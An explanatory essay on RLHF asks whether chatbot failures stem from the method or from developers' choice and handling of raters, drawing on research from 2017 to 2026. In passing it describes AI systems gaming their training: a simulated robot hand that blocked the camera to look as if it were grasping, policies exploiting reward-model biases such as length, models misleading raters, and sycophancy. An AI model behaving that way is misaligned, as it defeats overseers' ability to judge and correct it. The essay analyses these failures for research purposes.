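# Is RLHF a flawed method or a badly implemented one? The method's limits and the choice of human raters

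## How RLHF works and where people enter it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of what it produces. Developers use it for goals that people can recognise more easily than they can define. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can read two answers and say which one helped more. A team led by Paul Christiano popularised the technique in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games, and other researchers soon applied it to language models, which write text by predicting one word after another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as a key part of the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

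The same survey reports complaints that chatbots trained with RLHF still invent facts, sound sure when they are wrong, tell users what they want to hear and voice a narrow range of political opinion. Some critics blame the method, while others blame the way developers pick, instruct and supervise the people who judge the chatbots' answers. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what those people do and how developers use their judgements.

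### Three steps, one prompt

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why their sourdough loaf came out flat, and the developers have the model write two answers. Answer A attributes the problem to a weak starter (the live culture that makes the dough rise) and advises feeding it more often. Answer B lists seven possible causes and adds that it is hard to be sure which applies.

In the first step, a rater reads two answers and picks the better one. Raters are the people whose judgements are used in training, also called labelers, annotators or crowdworkers. Each choice is a preference comparison, and developers collect tens of thousands of them. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they had raters rank four to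 nine answers at a time, since a single ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Before this, raters had also written example answers for the model to imitate.

The second step produces a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single score for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts the model until the answers that raters picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The reward model then replaces the raters, because the next step requires scoring hundreds of thousands of new answers and paying people to read them all would cost too much.

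In the third step, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers. For the sourdough prompt, it has some chance of writing A, some chance of writing B, and a tiny chance of writing each other possible text.

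### What training does to a majority

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either one, and a larger gap makes them more likely to choose the higher-scored answer. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 75% of raters prefer A, the odds are 3 to 1 and the fitted gap is ln 3, about 1.10.

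Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to both answers changes nothing, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The same 75% preference for A, and so the same gap of ln 3, could come from three raters in four who always pick A because they like a direct answer, or from raters who each pick A three times out of four.

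For the third step, developers want high scores without letting the policy wander off. For a single prompt, the goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers y that the policy π writes. The second is the KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's own answers, which is zero when the two policies match. The number β measures optimisation pressure, and a larger β weakens the penalty. (Most papers use β for the weight of the penalty, which is the inverse.) Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse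 onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This distribution is the best policy because, written in terms of it, the objective for any policy is a constant minus 1/β times the divergence between that policy and this distribution. The divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two are identical.

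If A and B were the only possible answers, training with the fitted gap of ln 3 would multiply the starting odds of A by 3 to the power β.

| β | Chance of A if it started at 50% | Chance of A if it started at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 43% |
| 2 | 90% | 69% |
| 3 | 96% | 87% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, β = 1 reproduces the raters' split exactly. At β = 2, the same raters produce a chatbot that gives the minority's answer 10% of the time, although 25% of them preferred it. This happens even when no rater misjudges anything and the reward model has the gap between the answers exactly right. So training can make a chatbot favor the majority's answer more strongly than the raters did. That is an improvement if A is correct about the bread, because the chatbot gives the right answer 90% of the time instead of 75%. It is harder to defend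 on a matter of taste or politics.

Real settings can be far more extreme than those in the table. Ouyang and colleagues set the penalty at 0.02, which corresponds to β = 50. In the plain version of their training, the optimum at that setting would favour A by 3⁵⁰ to 1, and no baker would ever see B. But a finite run may end far from its optimum, so the result depends on when training stops as well as on β. Their run covered 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts.

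Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express the score in terms of the policy. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), aims at the same optimum as the reinforcement learning approach under whatever preference model developers assume, usually Bradley-Terry. The raters' role does not change.

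### Where people decide

The most obvious way people contribute to RLHF is as raters choosing between responses A and B. Developers also decide whose prompts to use, whom to hire as raters, how to test and instruct them, what form their answers take, what to do when they disagree, and when to stop training.

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a test page for the company's models. For most of the project, people had to join a waiting list to use that page, and the first people on the list were OpenAI employees.

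Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to do the judging through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They kept the team small so they could stay in close touch with it. Candidates went through a four-part screening. The first two parts measured how often they agreed with the researchers, first on which texts count as sensitive and then on how to rank several answers to a prompt. In the third, candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these from 1 to 7. In the fourth, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to spot sensitive speech. The researchers asked this because they wanted a team with broad coverage but could not legally hire by demographic group. The soft cut-offs were 75% on both agreement measures and 6 out of 7 for the writing, and the final selection was a judgement call.

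Casper and colleagues see a clear selection effect in this screening, because the researchers' own views help decide whose views the model learns from. The raters who passed did not represent any particular population, which matters to the extent that background shapes judgement. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%).

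For the work described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers spot-checked how well raters wrote in their chats with the model, rather than filtering them by agreement. They conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. They largely let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They told raters that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

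The instructions raters receive can affect their labels as much as the choice of raters does. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when grading the finished models. They also told raters to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. For example, the model answered that there was no way to accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. In the sourdough case, an instruction like that moves votes from A to B with the same raters.

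The rating interface determines what raters can express, and developers then discard some of that information. OpenAI's raters scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for problems such as harmful advice, and ranked the whole set. The interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but the researchers dropped the ties before fitting the reward model. Anthropic's raters could show how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, regardless of strength.

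Disagreement among raters got even less attention. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most of the InstructGPT comparisons, so nobody could see where a second rater would have differed. The fitting procedure then pools the comparisons by default and counts them all equally. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers might want to give extra weight to raters from that group.

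Raters have no say in the last decision, the choice of β and the length of the training run. These settings determine how strongly the model favours the answers most raters preferred, and whether training continues after higher scores stop meaning better answers, a problem researchers call overoptimisation.

In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI named its raters, researchers and customers as the sources of InstructGPT's preferences, and wrote that drawing on them does not guarantee alignment with any broader group. A second set of raters, who had skipped the screening and supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. That is decent evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 people. It is much weaker evidence about the wider public, because the second set came from the same two vendors,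 and GPT-3 was easy enough to improve on that people with quite different values could agree InstructGPT was better.

### How often early raters agreed

Agreement with researchers became a hiring standard because early raters often disagreed with them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that in OpenAI's first attempt at training language models this way, raters and researchers picked the same output only 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another. (They were choosing among several outputs, so these figures are not comparable with the rates below, which are for choices between two.) The researchers considered the resulting models fairly poor, although the raters considered them good. For the follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the team trained its raters closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement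 throughout.

Casper and colleagues give a range of 63% to 77% across the best-known early papers. These figures come from projects that finished by 2022.

| Paper | Who agreed with whom | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with researchers | 77% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% |
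| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Raters with researchers | about 63% |

Coin-flipping would produce 50% agreement, so none of these numbers seems impressive at first. If a population splits 75 to 25 on a comparison, as in the sourdough vote, two people drawn from it at random agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Agreement of 73% corresponds to a split of roughly 84 to 16. An average can also combine near-unanimity on some prompts with an even split on others.

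Two details in the table are hard to reconcile with the idea that better screening means cleaner data. The unscreened InstructGPT raters agreed with each other more than the screened ones did. And the researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other only 73% of the time (±4 points), slightly under the 75% that OpenAI later looked for in job candidates. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the disagreement existed even among careful, well-informed people, and that hiring more people like the researchers would not have removed it.

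### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use other training signals alongside human comparisons. Liu and colleagues still describe reward modelling followed by policy optimisation as the standard pipeline, but they also cover AI feedback, where a model judges instead of a person, and verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, for instance by running code against tests. Laboratories disclose little about how much they rely on each signal. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, next to safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and says this later training aims for behaviour that fits Claude's constitution, the company's written statement of the model's values. It gives no share or weight for the workers' choices there. OpenAI is less specific. Its system cards for GPT-5 (2025) and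 GPT-5.6 (2026) both list data from users, human trainers and researchers, and both describe reinforcement learning as the way its models learn to reason. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers material from experienced professionals, user interactions and synthetic data, but does not mention preference comparisons. OpenAI credits part of the same model's improvement in alignment to "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could refer to human graders, AI graders or automatic checks. People therefore still compare answers for at least one leading developer, but outsiders cannot tell from these documents how much of a current model's behaviour comes from those comparisons.

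## What it means to blame the method or the raters

People who call RLHF flawed and people who call it badly implemented often agree about what a chatbot got wrong but disagree about what would have to change to fix it. Casper and colleagues sort the known problems by the kind of fix they need. They call a problem fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, and tractable if better practice within RLHF could reasonably deal with it. They count as RLHF any method that combines feedback, reward modelling and policy optimisation.

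### Tractable and fundamental problems

In an appendix they give a reason for each label, covering 13 tractable problems and 10 fundamental ones. The main ones are these.

| Problem | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raters are unrepresentative or give poor feedback | Tractable | Developers can select and train raters better |
| A malicious rater poisons the data | Tractable | Better selection and quality checks help |
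| Raters make careless mistakes | Tractable (marginal) | Better working conditions help, though some mistakes will remain |
| Raters see only part of the situation | Tractable | Developers can show raters everything the policy observes |
| Training narrows the range of answers | Tractable | Some forms of reinforcement learning aim for a chosen spread of answers |
| Raters cannot judge hard tasks well | Fundamental | Human intelligence is limited |
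| Models can mislead raters | Fundamental | People stay fallible, especially against a policy trained to win their approval |
| A reward function captures one person's values poorly | Fundamental (marginal) | Better modelling helps, but nobody can model context perfectly |
| A reward model generalises badly from correct labels | Fundamental (marginal) | Better sampling helps, but a finite sample cannot cover every case |
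| Training exploits an imperfect reward model | Fundamental | Any imperfection leaves something to exploit |
| One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental | This limits AI alignment in general |

The authors call five of their 23 labels marginal, including the three marked here. Another is for the problem of attackers exploiting a trained policy, which they label tractable, although researchers had not managed to certify protection against realistic attacks. The fifth is for policies that fail in deployment even after training on correct rewards, which they label fundamental, although better sampling helps.

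"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes its distinction between tractable and fundamental problems as soft, and the marginal cases show this. It calls careless mistakes tractable and bad generalisation fundamental, but its reasons are nearly the same. Better practice can reduce both problems and nothing can eliminate them, so whether either counts as overcome depends on how much of it may remain.

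In the last row, Casper and colleagues argue that using one reward model for a diverse society lets the majority's preferences prevail, and they list this as a fundamental problem with RLHF. In the appendix, they call that label trivial because the problem is a broader limitation of AI alignment. If that is right, giving up RLHF would not solve the problem, so it does not fit their own definition of a fundamental problem very well.

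The distinction between "tractable" and "fundamental" problems is not the same as the distinction between the raters' faults and the method's. The paper proposes better selection, training, supervision or working conditions for raters for only four of the 13 tractable problems. For the other nine, it proposes better displays, data, tests, base models or training algorithms. It also lists as tractable both of the problems it singles out as rather unique to RLHF, which come from training a reward model and a policy together.

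Some of the fundamental problems also depend partly on choices that developers could change. For instance, comparisons do not record how much better one option is than another. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always value option A at 1, but value option B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest. A wins 60% of the comparisons, although B is worth 4 on average. Asking the same raters for numerical scores would fix this example, but scoring takes more effort and people calibrate scores poorly. Casper and colleagues are right that developers cannot escape the trade-off between feedback that is rich and feedback that is easy to collect, but developers can choose how much of one to give up for the other.

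### Four causes and two tests

Four labels fit these cases better than two.

A rater fault is a failure that would go away if developers selected, trained, paid or supervised their raters better. Examples include a rater skimming the two sourdough answers and picking the one with the friendlier opening, or a developer paying so little per comparison that everyone skims.

A developer's choice is a setting inside RLHF that developers could change while keeping the same raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists many of them: which criteria raters apply, how the instructions are worded, whether raters rank answers or write free text, how designers check the results, and whether they preserve disagreement or average it out. Working pipelines settle these questions in strikingly different ways, according to the same paper, and technical reports often leave the reasons partly or wholly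 unstated. (The paper also counts the selection of raters among the designers' decisions. It is one, but since changing it changes the raters, it belongs with rater faults here.)

A method limit is a failure that would remain with ideal raters, as long as training still optimises a score learned from their judgements. A shared human limit is a failure that no available rater could prevent and that affects every method relying on human judgement.

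If a different display, instruction, pooling rule or stopping point would fix a failure with the same raters, the cause is the developer's choice of settings. If no such change would fix it, two substitutions help find the cause. One is to replace the raters with the best people the developer could realistically hire. The other is to keep the original raters and use their judgement in a different way, for example by having them write answers for the model to imitate.

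| | Another method with the same raters also fails | Another method with the same raters succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Better raters cure the failure** | Rater fault | Either repair works, so both share the blame |
| **Better raters do not cure it** | Shared human limit | Method limit |

Conflicts of value fall in the bottom left of the scheme. Thoughtful raters from opposed political camps will still disagree, and a company that replaced them with written principles would still have to decide whose principles to use. A few problems don't fit the scheme. For example, any trained system can encounter situations in use that it never encountered in training, whether or not people supplied the training signal.

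Replacing the method is informative only to the extent that the new method differs from the old one. Direct preference optimisation, for example, aims at the same optimum as standard RLHF, so a failure that persists after switching from one to the other could still be a limit of the method. In principle, an experiment could test all four combinations of original and replacement raters and methods, but most arguments about RLHF rely on imagining the results.

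### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects. Human evaluators watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

More careful evaluators would not have helped much, because the flat image gave them too little information about depth. A different method that relied on the same people and the same video would not have helped much either. If the evaluators had instead picked out successful attempts for the robot to imitate, they would have included the fake grasps. If we consider only these two changes, the failure seems to come from a limit that human evaluators share.

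But OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate. The fix required neither better evaluators nor a new method, so the failure came from a developer's choice. Such settings therefore have to be considered before the method or the raters are blamed.

Casper and colleagues reach a similar verdict. They classify the case as one of raters seeing only part of the situation, a problem they call tractable. It would fit just as well under models that mislead raters, which they call a fundamental problem, and OpenAI itself presented it as an example of policies that trick their evaluators. Both readings are defensible because one describes the particular trick, which the white lines removed, and the other describes what the training rewarded, which they did not change. The training still rewarded looking like a successful grasp, so a robot trained that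 way gains from any other trick the evaluators miss.

If developers can always find a fix like the white lines, the tendency to fool evaluators is a nuisance that good engineering keeps in check. It is much more serious on tasks that are too hard for raters to judge even when they have all the relevant information.

### Long answers

When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it acknowledged that the model was often too wordy. It blamed both the raters, who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and the training, which suffered from overoptimisation.

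Raters who prefer longer answers are not necessarily making a mistake, because a longer answer is often more helpful. Their preference also seems to have a limit. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, reports that human annotators tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was large, though neither tendency was very pronounced.

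Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, the reward model learns this exactly, and the starting policy writes either answer with equal probability. With a KL penalty weight of 1, the trained model writes the longer answer 55% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, the odds of 55 to 45 are raised to the tenth power, and the model writes it 88% of the time. If the raters had no preference for length, the figure would stay at 50% at either weight. A heavier KL penalty or different raters would each have prevented most of the problem, so it makes little sense to ask whether the method or the raters were responsible.

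The reward model may also exaggerate what raters want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five surface features of answers, including length, list formatting and jargon. For each feature, the researchers used a language model to produce 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. In the pairs for length, for example, one answer was padded with redundant phrases. Three people then judged each pair. Averaged over the five features, exaggerating a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of reward models. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

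That is fairly good evidence that a reward model can rate padding more highly than people do. It is weaker evidence that the reward models failed to match their own raters' preferences, because the people who judged the test pairs were not the people whose choices trained the models. Padding is also easier to notice when it is the main difference between two answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models with extra examples in which the exaggerated version lost. A language model wrote the new versions, so the repair needed no new raters. Disagreement with the human majority fell to 32.5% on average, though for length it fell by only 3.4 percentage points. A complete repair of this kind would make the problem a developer's choice, but so far the repair is only partial.

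Developers can also penalize long answers directly. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model while deducting points for every token (a word or piece of a word). The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, although its scores on a multiple-choice test held steady. Confidence and accuracy didn't change in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change.

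Lamparth and colleagues explain that length, confidence and similar features all correlate somewhat with quality and with each other, so penalizing one leads training to exploit the others. Developers can easily miss this because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, while the policy then writes new ones. The researchers prove that no score computed on the fixed collection can show whether a bias has been removed or has moved to another feature, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to tell the difference.

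A test of one small model with one blunt penalty doesn't show that every correction will backfire. A penalty that applied only to padding might work better than one that applies to every word. Still, the result resembles the robot hand example. Developers can adjust length on its own with the raters they have. The model's tendency to exploit whatever raters mildly like, or whatever the reward model wrongly predicts they like, is more likely to be a limit of the method.

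### How either side can win by definition

Whether we blame the method or the raters depends on how much we assume an ideal rater knows. A defender of RLHF can imagine raters who know every fact, find every bug and never fall for a confident tone. Such raters have none of the usual human limits, so many failures look like hiring problems. A critic can instead imagine attentive contractors with a few minutes per comparison, and blame the method because most errors would still occur with them.

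The best raters a developer could realistically hire are a fairer standard, although still a vague one. A company can pay doctors to judge medical answers, but probably not for every comparison. Casper and colleagues list the trade-off between cost and quality as a fundamental problem with RLHF. Any other method that relies on paid human judgement has the same trade-off.

Whether a problem counts as a limit of the method also depends on what "RLHF" means. Casper and colleagues argue that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, but they also suggest reward models that keep track of several groups of raters or several objectives. Such a system still collects feedback, fits a reward model and optimises a policy, so by their own definition it is still RLHF. Under that definition, using a single score is an implementation choice, and the remaining problem is disagreement between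 people, which no training method removes. Someone who uses "RLHF" to mean the standard recipe, which fits one score to everyone's pooled choices, can fairly call the same problem a limit of the method.

Casper and colleagues call the narrowing of a model's answers tractable because developers could use a form of reinforcement learning that aims for a chosen spread of answers instead of the highest score. A critic would say that this is a different method, even if it is still called RLHF.

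Almost every RLHF failure can be blamed on implementation if we assume all-knowing raters and define RLHF loosely, or on the method if we assume ordinary raters and a fixed recipe. Neither conclusion is useful to a developer. A claim that specifies the raters, the time they had and the version of RLHF is narrower, but someone could test it.

### Who holds which position

The philosophers Barman, Lohse and de Regt make the most direct case for blaming the choice of raters. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, they argue that a lack of diversity in human feedback plays a crucial role in several of RLHF's problems, including political imbalance and amplified bias. They draw on work in the philosophy of science arguing that people in different social positions notice different errors, and that comparing their views exposes assumptions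 each group would have missed. They argue that individual raters don't have to be balanced, because balance can emerge from several clear and conflicting points of view. They present diversity as a remedy for some problems and doubt that any single remedy would solve them all.

The argument is persuasive about errors that only some people are in a position to notice, but it is weaker where the new raters are outvoted. Suppose a company's raters all prefer answer A, and it then recruits enough new people for a quarter of the pool to prefer B. With standard pooling, the result is the same as in the sourdough vote. If the model starts out even between the two, training at β = 2 (a KL penalty with a weight of 0.5) leaves answer B with only 10%. Training would remove much of the difference that the new raters introduced. Diversity among raters therefore needs a suitable pooling rule, which the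 developer chooses.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) focuses on the condition raters are in rather than who they are. It argues that a rater's mood, attention and self-control during a session can affect the recorded choice, and that these effects can skew the combined data in one direction even when raters work independently. If so, hiring more people under the same conditions would not average the effect away, but improving the conditions might reduce it. The paper presents this as a plausible and testable source of distortion but does not measure its size.

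At the other end, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that RLHF's failures "are not engineering accidents". They argue that no system can combine three properties: faithful representation of diverse values, robustness to attacks and changed conditions, and a manageable amount of computation. They calculate that achieving the first two to a high standard for a global population would take a number of operations that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a context.

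Sahoo and colleagues state their result for any alignment procedure, so if it holds, switching from RLHF to another procedure would not avoid the problem. Their definition of representation is also weaker than the name suggests. It requires only that the estimated value of a policy be close to its average value across the population, and a model can meet that standard while serving a minority badly. That average is also practical to estimate. If values run from 0 to 1, a random sample of about 38,000 people is enough to estimate it for one fixed policy to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, however large the population (by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error). The exponential term in their result comes from the number of contexts, not the number of people. The remedies they recommend, such as settling on a core set of values or defending only against plausible attacks,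 are choices for developers.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the problem lies in human judgement itself, because people often answer questions on which they have no settled view or make up a preference on the spot. They found that raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little about who was inconsistent, so such raters are hard to screen out in advance. They do not want developers to abandon RLHF, and they expect the same weakness wherever human judgement serves as the standard, including content moderation and the written principles that guide AI feedback. The weakness is therefore mostly a shared human limit, although developers could immediately adopt some of the proposed remedies, such as clearer questions and repeated items that reveal inconsistency.

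Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes a similar view of people but a relaxed view of the consequences. In the chapter *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert argues that RLHF will never be fully solved. Preferences change over time and with presentation, people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and social choice theory shows that no way of combining preferences meets every reasonable standard of fairness. He still considers RLHF useful because in practice developers apply it to more manageable matters of style and performance, rather than using it to settle what people value. That defence works well for problems such as badly formatted chatbot answers, but it is less reassuring when companies use human comparisons to decide what a model should refuse to do.

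Casper and colleagues would keep RLHF as one layer of protection among several. They quote Paul Christiano, who described it in 2023 as a "basic solution" meant to make harder alignment problems easier to work on, and they recommend adding measures such as outside audits, attacks on the model by testers, and research into the model's internal workings. Each measure has weaknesses, but they hope the weaknesses will differ. They acknowledge that developers may struggle to find such measures, because many of RLHF's problems are not unique to it.

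## Who is asked, and how far it changes the model

A critic who says a company hired the wrong raters needs some idea of what the right ones would have done. A company has reason to recruit a cross-section of the public if it advertises its chatbot as reflecting public values, but not if it wants the chatbot to write in the house style. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto separates three jobs raters might be doing and finds that developers rarely say which one they have in mind.

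### Three jobs for a rater

Raters may try to answer as the designers would in cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers can overrule them. Raters may instead supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive. Or they may have authority to decide. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature", whose verdict counts because of whom its members represent, even if the designers think it is mistaken.

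Suppose 101 raters judge whether an answer is harmful, and 76 of them say yes. If their job is to extend the designers' judgement, some of them have misread the designers, who can settle the matter by looking at the answer. If harm is a matter of fact, the majority is good evidence. Even if each rater were right only 60% of the time, a majority of 101 would be right about 98% of the time, as long as their mistakes were independent. If the question is what the community thinks, the result is the three-to-one split, and recording only "harmful" discards most of that information. If the raters have authority, the majority may be entitled to decide, but whether the other 25 deserve some protection is a question of fairness that can't be settled by better measurement.

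| Raters' job | Whom to hire | How to check their work | How to pool their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own answers | A majority is usually enough |
| Give evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | See whether raters agree with each other | A majority is usually enough |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A cross-section, or people who know the community well | Don't require agreement with anyone | Keep the percentages |
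| Decide with authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Don't require agreement with anyone | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Screening raters for agreement with the designers suits the job in the top row of the table but defeats the purpose of the one in the bottom row. Suppose half the public would agree with the designers on 85% of questions and the other half on 65%. On a 40-question test with a pass mark of 75%, about 97% of the first group would pass and about 12% of the second. The first group would then make up roughly 89% of the rater pool, and the pool's majority verdicts would mostly match the designers' views. That is why Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent".

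OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters in this way but never claimed that they represented the public. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and the screening made sense for that purpose. Anthropic's early raters, who mostly followed their own ideas of helpfulness and harm, seem to have served more as sources of evidence, and the researchers hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne points out that Anthropic also kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which let the researchers' own judgement influence the ratings.

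Neither pool can be treated as representative of the public, and little is known about who was in them beyond OpenAI's small survey of its own raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) counts 115 raters in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and classes it as unbalanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Both pools come from work published in 2022, so they don't show who rates current models.

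The strength of Barman, Lohse and de Regt's complaint that rater pools are too narrow therefore depends on the raters' role. The complaint has force if raters supply evidence or hold authority. If they only extend the designers' judgement, we would expect the pool to resemble the designers, and a critic's real objection is to letting the designers decide.

Coyne would have developers assign different questions to different people. Designers could settle the chatbot's tone, experts could check drug doses, and a cross-section of the community could judge what is offensive. A representative panel with authority could decide whether the chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. This is sensible, if expensive, but somebody still has to weigh the results when they conflict. Coyne replies that developers must then ask who should do the weighing, but that is the same problem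 of deciding whom to ask.

### Training a separate model on each group's ratings

The choice of raters matters little in practice unless it changes the resulting model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Each person rated five chatbot answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The five-point scale ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

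All the answers came from one small open model without safety training, and all the prompts touched on gender. The model also answered in different roles, such as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. This gave raters much to disagree about, and in about 85% of cases, raters of the same answer did not all give it the same score.

Some of that disagreement was between groups. The paper reports that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure compares odds, not scores. If a woman has a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, a man has a 45% chance. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of finding an answer emotionally aware, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White ones. The abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, which is the result for sensitivity. Many other plausible gaps did not appear. Germans and Americans did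 not differ reliably on any of the five qualities, and neither liberals and conservatives nor Black and White participants differed reliably on toxicity.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, separately on each group's ratings. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), turning the ratings into pairs of answers with the higher-rated one marked as preferred. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and judged emotional awareness as present or absent. A difference of 0.05 in emotional awareness therefore means that about five more answers in every hundred were judged to show it.

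| Groups compared | Quality | Chance of a "yes" rating, if the group named first is at 50% | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | 50% and 45% | Women's models 0.035 lower |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 50% and 56% | Liberals' models 0.049 higher |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | 50% and 59% | White participants' models 0.046 higher |

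These are averages over the seven models, and all three are statistically reliable. The choice of raters therefore does change the model, though not by much. The differences between models look somewhat smaller than the gaps between raters, but the comparison is rough because one column shows people's ratings and the other shows a machine's.

Conservatives and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. This can happen because training compares answers with each other, so if a group rates every answer generously, the generosity cancels out. Only the order in which a group ranks the answers affects the model, so a gap in average ratings is a poor guide to how the trained models will differ.

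GPT-4o-mini, the judge, applies a standard of emotional awareness that may be closer to that of liberal or White raters. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time, but two experts can't represent the rater groups. The study didn't survey conservative or Black users about the models, so it can't show whether one model would serve them worse than another.

### How well a group predicts a rater

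People within each group disagreed a great deal about toxicity. Ali and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and it was 0.38 for both women and men. Because the conservatives in these data hardly shared a view of toxicity, a developer who adds a few conservatives to a pool of raters is not adding "the conservative view."

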